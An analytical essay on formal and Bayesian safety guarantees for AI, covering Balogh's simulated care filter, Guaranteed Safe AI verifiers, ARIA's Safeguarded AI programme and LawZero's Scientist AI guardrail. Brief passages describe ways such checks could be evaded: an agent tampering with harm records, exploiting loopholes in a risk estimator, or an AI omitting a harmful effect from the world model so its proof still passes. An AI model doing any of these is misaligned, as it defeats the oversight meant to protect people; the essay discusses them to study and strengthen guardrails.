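Until someone writes $C_0$, LeCun's proposal consists only of a planner that searches for actions with a low predicted cost, and an intention to keep that formula fixed. Neither protects anyone by itself. Keeping the formula fixed would also preserve any mistakes in it, which engineers could not correct if the ban on outside changes applied to them. Both proposals are design intentions, and Hinton's is even less specific because it leaves open what kind of component the instinct would be.

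Balogh shows what changes when someone does write the function, using a small simulated world. Simulated people sometimes ask for water, and a network called the child must bring it within two steps or lose the chance. The child also earns rewards for its own task. If the water is poisoned, the child can swap it. Balogh grades the outcomes in advance: 1 for no harm, 0.2 for a missed request and 0 for poisoning. The child's measure of "care" scores each action by the best grade the child can still guarantee after taking it. The table shows these scores when someone has asked for water, two steps remain and the water is poisoned.

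| Action | Grade for this step alone | Best grade still guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | 0 |
| Do own task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Do a faster version of own task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Swap the water | 1 | 1 |

If any actions have a guaranteed grade of at least 0.5, the child must choose from those, so it has to swap the water. If it used the single-step grades instead, its own task would also pass, and the request would go unmet.

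This kind of filter does not depend on how rewarding the child's own task becomes. If the network instead multiplied each reward by its grade, helping, with a reward of 3 and a grade of 1, would lose to any task with a grade of 0.2 and a reward above 15. Balogh proves that the filter's decisions stay the same as the child's own reward grows without limit, provided that three conditions hold. The child's model of what happens next must be correct, it must describe each situation exactly by one of 27 roles, and later training must be unable to alter the care measure except through a protected procedure. In 486 test episodes, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm.

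Without the family terms, the care measure is a list of 27 scores with a cut-off, and in a matched comparison it made the same decisions as a shield that looks ahead. The "mother" is a second network that supplies the training scores. In some runs, Balogh trained this network only on situations that the "child's" current behaviour produced. Its measured error was about one in a million on those situations, but between 13 and 27 percent over all situations and actions. Balogh removed the discrepancy by having the network also score the actions the child had not chosen, which is feasible in a world small enough to list them all.

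## Guarantees stated relative to a formal or Bayesian world model

Balogh could say exactly when the care measure's proof applied because 27 roles described the whole simulated world. Researchers in two efforts want guarantees about machines in the real world, where nobody can list every situation. In both efforts, they use the term "world model" and state in their technical papers what their guarantees depend on. Their work is therefore a good test of whether using a borrowed label has to obscure those conditions.

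### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. They think testing alone cannot supply one, because testers may miss serious failures. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. They compare AI safety to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

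Their design adds three parts to an AI system:

- The world model predicts what would happen in the world as a result of each output.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier computes or bounds how well the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The AI system itself can be a network that nobody understands, provided that the verifier approves what it does.

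In the formal definition, a world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions for what comes next. A set is useful when nobody can justify a single number, as when a forecaster will say only that the chance of rain is between 10 and 40 percent. If $\pi$ is the system's rule for choosing actions, a typical guarantee has the form

$$\max_{P \in m} P(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \epsilon,$$

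where $P$ ranges over everything the model allows. The verifier computes this bound inside the model. It becomes a bound on harm in the real world only if the model allows at least one possibility as bad as reality. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where that is feasible.

The label "world model" hides very little here, because the definition states the component's inputs and outputs. The claim would keep the same condition if the component were called F5. "Guaranteed safe" is more misleading, because the definition also accepts an estimate of an upper bound that would become correct with unlimited computation, and such an estimate may still be too low when someone uses it.

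### A proof about a drone

A small invented example shows how a verifier can prove a bound, and how much the bound depends on the model. A drone hovers 10 metres from a power line, with open space behind it. In the model, the wind each second moves the drone one metre towards the line with probability 1/3 and one metre away with probability 2/3. The specification says that the drone must never touch the line. Someone proposes the function

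$$V(d) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the line in metres. A checker can quickly confirm that $V$ is never negative, that it equals 1 at the line, and that on average it doesn't change from one second to the next:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{d-1} + \tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{d+1} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{d}.$$

The average of $V$ over many flights therefore stays at its starting value, $V(10) = 1/1024$. Since $V = 1$ when a flight touches the line, at most 1/1024 of flights, or about 0.1 percent, can touch it.

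Now suppose the real probability of moving towards the line is 0.4. The chance of touching it is then $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7 percent. If the real probability is 1/2, the drone is certain to touch the line eventually. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem, because the mistake is in the wind measurements.

### Grades for each part

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if engineers could build it.

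| Part | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that a machine may have generated, tested against human-made models or fully audited by experts | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics, or a property that holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None, or the intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties, or logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts | A full account of everything people might want in every context |
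| Verifier (0 to 10) | None, or improvised tests | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures | A proven bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

They say that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above, one that can at least calculate how much it has not yet covered. A high level for one part does not make up for a low level in another. A level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator establishes something about the simulator but, as the drone example shows, may establish little about the real world.

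The top grade for a world model involves no world model. Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gave what seems to be an example in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. His group started with a neural network that had learned to add numbers, extracted an ordinary program from it, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof concerns only inputs and outputs, so no fact about the world could overturn it. But verifying that a piece of advice won't hurt anyone requires predicting what people will do with it.

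The paper's example of a household robot shows how easily a world model can leave something out. The specification includes ensuring that no harm comes to humans. The sketch of the world model lists the layouts of homes, the household tasks and the constraints on the robot, but not the people who live there. Under the paper's requirement, a finished model would have to include them and anything about them that affects the risk, such as a nut allergy or a habit of leaving toys on the stairs.

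### Cells, people and chaotic systems

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He argued that even with such rules, software would have difficulty getting data on starting conditions accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues had already conceded part of this, noting that a perfect model of physics would not be enough for a verifier to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells.

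Zac Hatfield-Dodds put the point about biology more bluntly in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one proposal was asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". How strong this objection is depends on what the designers promise. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If that means a fixed list of sequences, the machine can check every order against the list, and the proof needs no biology. They also describe a more ambitious system that would bound the risk of harmful uses for any sequence. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to that system, because it requires a model of how molecular structure causes disease. The list is far easier to verify, but it doesn't protect against pathogens that aren't on it.

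Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest defining a set of possible behaviours, rather than predicting one, and having the verifier check that the specification holds for all of them. For example, if a person's hand can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second and a robot arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the hand can travel up to 60 centimetres in that time. If the arm stays farther away than that, plus the distance it travels while stopping, it will stop before the hand can reach it, whatever the person intends.

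This works by giving up some usefulness, since a robot that keeps that distance cannot hand anyone a cup. A chatbot would have to give up more. Someone given accurate advice about a painkiller could still swallow the whole packet, so a verifier that covered every possible reaction would reject almost all medical advice. To allow more advice, the designers would have to exclude some reactions as too unlikely, which would require evidence about how people behave.

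A more general objection is that the world is too complex and chaotic for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that at each step, if the model has been right so far, the chance that it goes wrong is at most $\eta$. If a proof shows that the system stays safe for $n$ steps according to the model, the probability that it stays safe in reality is at least

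$$(1-\eta)^n.$$

With $\eta$ at one in 10,000 and one step per second, this gives 70 percent for an hour and 6 percent for an eight-hour day. The real figures could be much higher, because many errors in a model cause no harm. But a useful guarantee over a long period requires a very small $\eta$, and only evidence about the world can show that $\eta$ is small. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period and then checking it again, which keeps $n$ low.

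They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This supports the claim that good models can exist, but not that a verifier would have one. A planner can choose plans whose outcomes it predicts well, whereas a verifier has to account for whatever might go wrong. A machine can also cause an accident without predicting anything accurately.

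Proponents' best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. If the model states the wind speed its designers assumed, a regulator can ask how they measured it. The designers can also check the assumption during operation and hand control to a backup when observations contradict the model. The assumption may still be false, but stating it gives other people a better chance of finding the mistake.

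### What became of Safeguarded AI

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a £59 million programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was for advanced AI to do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams across the UK would work on applications.

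ARIA has since changed much of the plan. In November 2025 it stopped a competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen no team, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into software tools.

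It then cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, that work was meant to show that a verified interface would carry much less risk than open access to a general-purpose chatbot, but faster progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk systems might not become openly available. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*, the new director, Nora Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of its use, so they do not settle the dispute over whether engineers can model the physical world well enough.

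The applications work now starts with cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Some aim to contain AI agents or protect code on millions of Android devices. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme, as an encouraging precedent. Its formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard.

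Software suits this approach because a program follows rules that engineers can write down, but any guarantee still holds only relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

ARIA says it is still building and testing the toolkit, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. The completed work includes foundations for later guarantees. In one application, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists theoretical work, such as Mirco Giacobbe's at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates, a family of proofs that includes the drone's function $V$.

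AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of major mathematical results, so finding proofs may soon be the easier part of verification. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. In a public letter, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, she says getting these right for a real system remains very hard. If an AI agent wrote both the world model and the proof, it could omit a harmful effect from the model, and a proof checker would still accept the proof.

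### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposes a different source for the world model. In June 2025 he launched LawZero (2025), a nonprofit that works on what it calls "safe-by-design" AI. Its main project is the Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents as a safer alternative to building ever more capable agents.

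The design has two main components. A world model uses the data to assign probabilities to many possible theories of how the world works, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. According to Worden's *AI and World Models*, the inference machine may give several possible answers to a question, each with its probability, so the system need not commit to one theory. Worden notes that Bengio has not explicitly said whether the world model covers social life, but believes it is meant to.

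"Scientist" is a borrowed label too, and it could mislead, because human scientists want to win grants and prizes and to be right. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero researchers Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base the comparison on scientific theories, which they say describe what is and do not prescribe what ought to be. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (roughly, the means to affect the world), and want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

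The 2025 proposal describes ways to do this. One is to fix the training objective so that it does not depend on interactions with the real world. A program rewarded when its forecasts came true might learn to make self-fulfilling ones, such as a warning that starts a run on a bank. A program trained on a fixed set of records would get no reward for doing this. Another way is to ask only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody read the answer.

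LawZero also wants to use its predictor, the Scientist AI, as a guardrail for other AI systems. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), when an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and the system blocks it if the risk is too high. The agent may still have dangerous goals, so safety depends on the Scientist AI's estimates, and its lack of desires does not make them accurate.

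### Average risk and cautious risk

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how a guardrail can bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is true. They consider a set of theories that all fit the data, one of which is true. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm could underestimate the risk if the true theory predicts more harm than most of the others. Using the highest estimate cannot underestimate the risk, because that estimate is at least as high as the true theory's. Since some theories are more plausible than others, Bengio and colleagues also weight the theories by plausibility.

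Suppose a household robot proposes to top up a bucket of ammonia-based floor cleaner from an unlabelled bottle, and there are two theories about whether the bottle contains water or bleach. Bleach would react with the ammonia to produce toxic fumes.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm if true | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 |
| Bleach | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

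The average probability of harm is

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.5 \approx 0.026.$$

The cautious bound is 0.5, the estimate from the bleach theory. A guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 5 percent would let the robot pour if the guardrail used the average, but not if it used the cautious bound.

The average is a sensible figure for many unrelated decisions if the weights are right, but it is less reassuring when one mistake affects every decision. If a cleaning company's 20 robots all carry bottles from the same delivery and the bottles contain bleach, about 10 of the robots will cause harm.

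### When the cautious bound holds

Bengio and colleagues prove that a simple guardrail rule eventually works if the data are independent samples from one fixed source. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of weight and estimated probability of harm, here the bleach theory, and uses that theory's estimate. After enough data, the true probability of harm will be no higher than the estimate, but the theorem puts no limit on how much data this takes.

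Data from a working robot are rarely independent, because what it observes depends on what it did before. For this case the guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let $P(\tau^*)$ be the weight that the true theory $\tau^*$ had before any data arrived. If

$$\alpha < \delta\, P(\tau^*),$$

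then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at all times and for every action:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau\ \text{kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau).$$

The proof uses the same kind of reasoning as the drone example. The true theory produced the data, so the data seldom count heavily against it. Bengio and colleagues show that 1 divided by the true theory's weight does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight therefore never falls below $\delta$ times its original value, which is enough for the guardrail to keep the theory.

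In the robot's case, suppose the water and bleach theories each started with a weight of at least 0.25, and the designers accept a 5 percent chance that the bound fails. Then $\delta P(\tau^*)$ is at least 0.0125, so they can set $\alpha$ to 0.01. The bleach theory now has a weight of 0.05, so the guardrail keeps it and the bound is 0.5.

Evidence can lower the bound. Imagine that the robot has a chlorine sensor which misses bleach one time in ten and never reacts to water. If the sensor detects nothing, the weight of the bleach theory falls to

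$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.1}{0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 0.005.$$

This is below 0.01, so the guardrail drops the bleach theory. The bound falls to 0.001, and the robot may pour.

But suppose the bottle contains petrol and the bucket stands next to a lit stove. The sensor detects no chlorine and the guardrail approves the action, although the real probability of harm may be 0.9. Neither the average nor the cautious bound covers a theory the designers left out. A theory that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever the robot observes, so Bengio and colleagues state that the true theory must have some weight from the start.

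If no theory on the list is true and the data are independent, the weight moves towards the theories that predict the data best. A theory that best predicts ordinary observations could still be badly wrong about a rare accident, so this gives no bound on harm.

A faulty record of harm creates a similar problem. On one theory, a variable shows whether harm occurred; on another, it shows whether someone recorded harm. As long as the records are correct, both theories predict the same data, so the data cannot distinguish them. If an agent tampers with the records, the new data will support the theory about recording. Bengio and colleagues point out that a sufficiently cautious guardrail would probably still keep both theories until the first failure, so it could block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

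### Testing the bound on an exploding machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulation in which an agent chooses among 10 options on a machine, up to 25 times per episode. Each option gives a random reward whose average depends on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ theories, one for each possible list. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a set limit, so the agent's goal of getting high rewards conflicts with safety. They ran each guardrail for 10,000 episodes.

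One guardrail was given the true theory, an advantage a real guardrail would not have. It prevented nearly all explosions when it blocked actions at a low enough risk, but explosions were common when it allowed a risk of up to 10 percent per action. Small risks add up over repeated actions, so 25 actions with a 10 percent risk each would cause at least one explosion about 93 percent of the time. Risks add up in the same way when people can ask a language model repeatedly.

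The cautious guardrail blocked almost everything when $\alpha$ was near 0, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little. It blocked very little with $\alpha$ near 1, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values gave results closer to those of a guardrail that used the average.

The theorem covers only part of this range. The agent began with equal weight on all 1,024 theories, so a 5 percent chance of failure requires $\alpha$ to be below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005. Once $\alpha$ reaches $1/1{,}024$, or about 0.001, the theorem gives no assurance. The middle settings were more useful to the agent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee their safety. The experiment also satisfied the main assumption by design, since the true theory was always among the 1,024. It shows how much performance the agent loses to caution when the list is complete, but a household robot's list would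 be far longer and probably incomplete.

### From exact to learned probabilities

A computer can update 1,024 weights exactly, but nobody can do this for all plausible theories of a kitchen, let alone a society. Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate the weights. The theorem holds for the exact weights, so an error in the network's estimates can invalidate the guarantee. If the network gave the bleach theory a weight of 0.005 when the exact weight was 0.05, the guardrail would drop that theory and report a risk of 0.001 instead of 0.5.

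They list this as an open problem, along with how to search for a cautious theory quickly, how to turn a natural-language description of harm into something a machine can calculate, and how to stop the agent that proposes actions from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. The last problem also arises when a planner searches a learned model, but here the search and the estimate belong to separate systems.

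LawZero's later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), covers training the network. A language model trained to imitate text may repeat a popular falsehood. The new method rewrites the claim as a fact about its source. For example, "this bottle contains water" becomes "the label said that this bottle contains water", which is true even if the label is wrong. The predictor must also estimate the probability that the bottle contains water, as one possible explanation of the label.

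The correct answer for such a statement is the Bayesian posterior, the probability implied by the data and the starting weights. The paper sets out formal claims about how closely the trained predictor matches the posterior. One is that, for statements nobody can observe directly, the predictor correctly estimates whether the posterior lies inside or outside a specified interval. This addresses the gap between exact and learned inference, but it doesn't solve the problem of the missing theory. If nobody gave petrol any starting weight, a predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still approve the robot's plan.

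"Honesty" is therefore another borrowed label that needs a definition. An honest person says what they believe. In LawZero's paper, training the predictor to approximate the posterior encourages both honesty and accuracy. Like an honest witness, such a predictor can still be wrong when the evidence is misleading or when nobody has considered the right explanation.

### How the condition fares in public summaries

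LawZero announced the 2026 paper in a press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Comparing such announcements with the technical work shows where the condition tends to be left out.

| Source | Wording | Does the wording include the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues | "satisfies the safety specification relative to the world model" | Yes |
| Ammann, revised plan | "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model" | Yes |
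| Ammann, public letter | "only as strong as the specification it checks against" | Yes, and she adds the assumptions |
| ARIA, programme page | "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety" | No |
| University of Oxford | "quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems" | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | "depend on the unknown true theory having nonzero prior weight" | Yes |
| LawZero, press release | "honest predictions about the world" | No |
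| Campus Technology | "block actions deemed too risky" | No |

The technical papers state plainly that the guarantees are relative to a world model, but most of the shorter descriptions for the public leave this out. Ammann's letter inviting people to apply for funding is an exception. It includes the warning in a single sentence, so a lack of space doesn't fully explain why others omit it. None of the short versions is false, but a reader could easily take "quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems" to be a statement about the world.

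The omission would matter most in law. In his talk, Tegmark proposed making artificial general intelligence "without provable safety bounds" illegal, and compared this to the rules for selling medicines. If a law required only a bound, a developer could comply with a valid proof about a world model that left out the people most likely to be hurt. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a better arrangement, in which developers disclose every assumption behind the proof and a regulator can reject any it finds unacceptable. The drone's developer, for example, would submit the wind measurements along with the proof.
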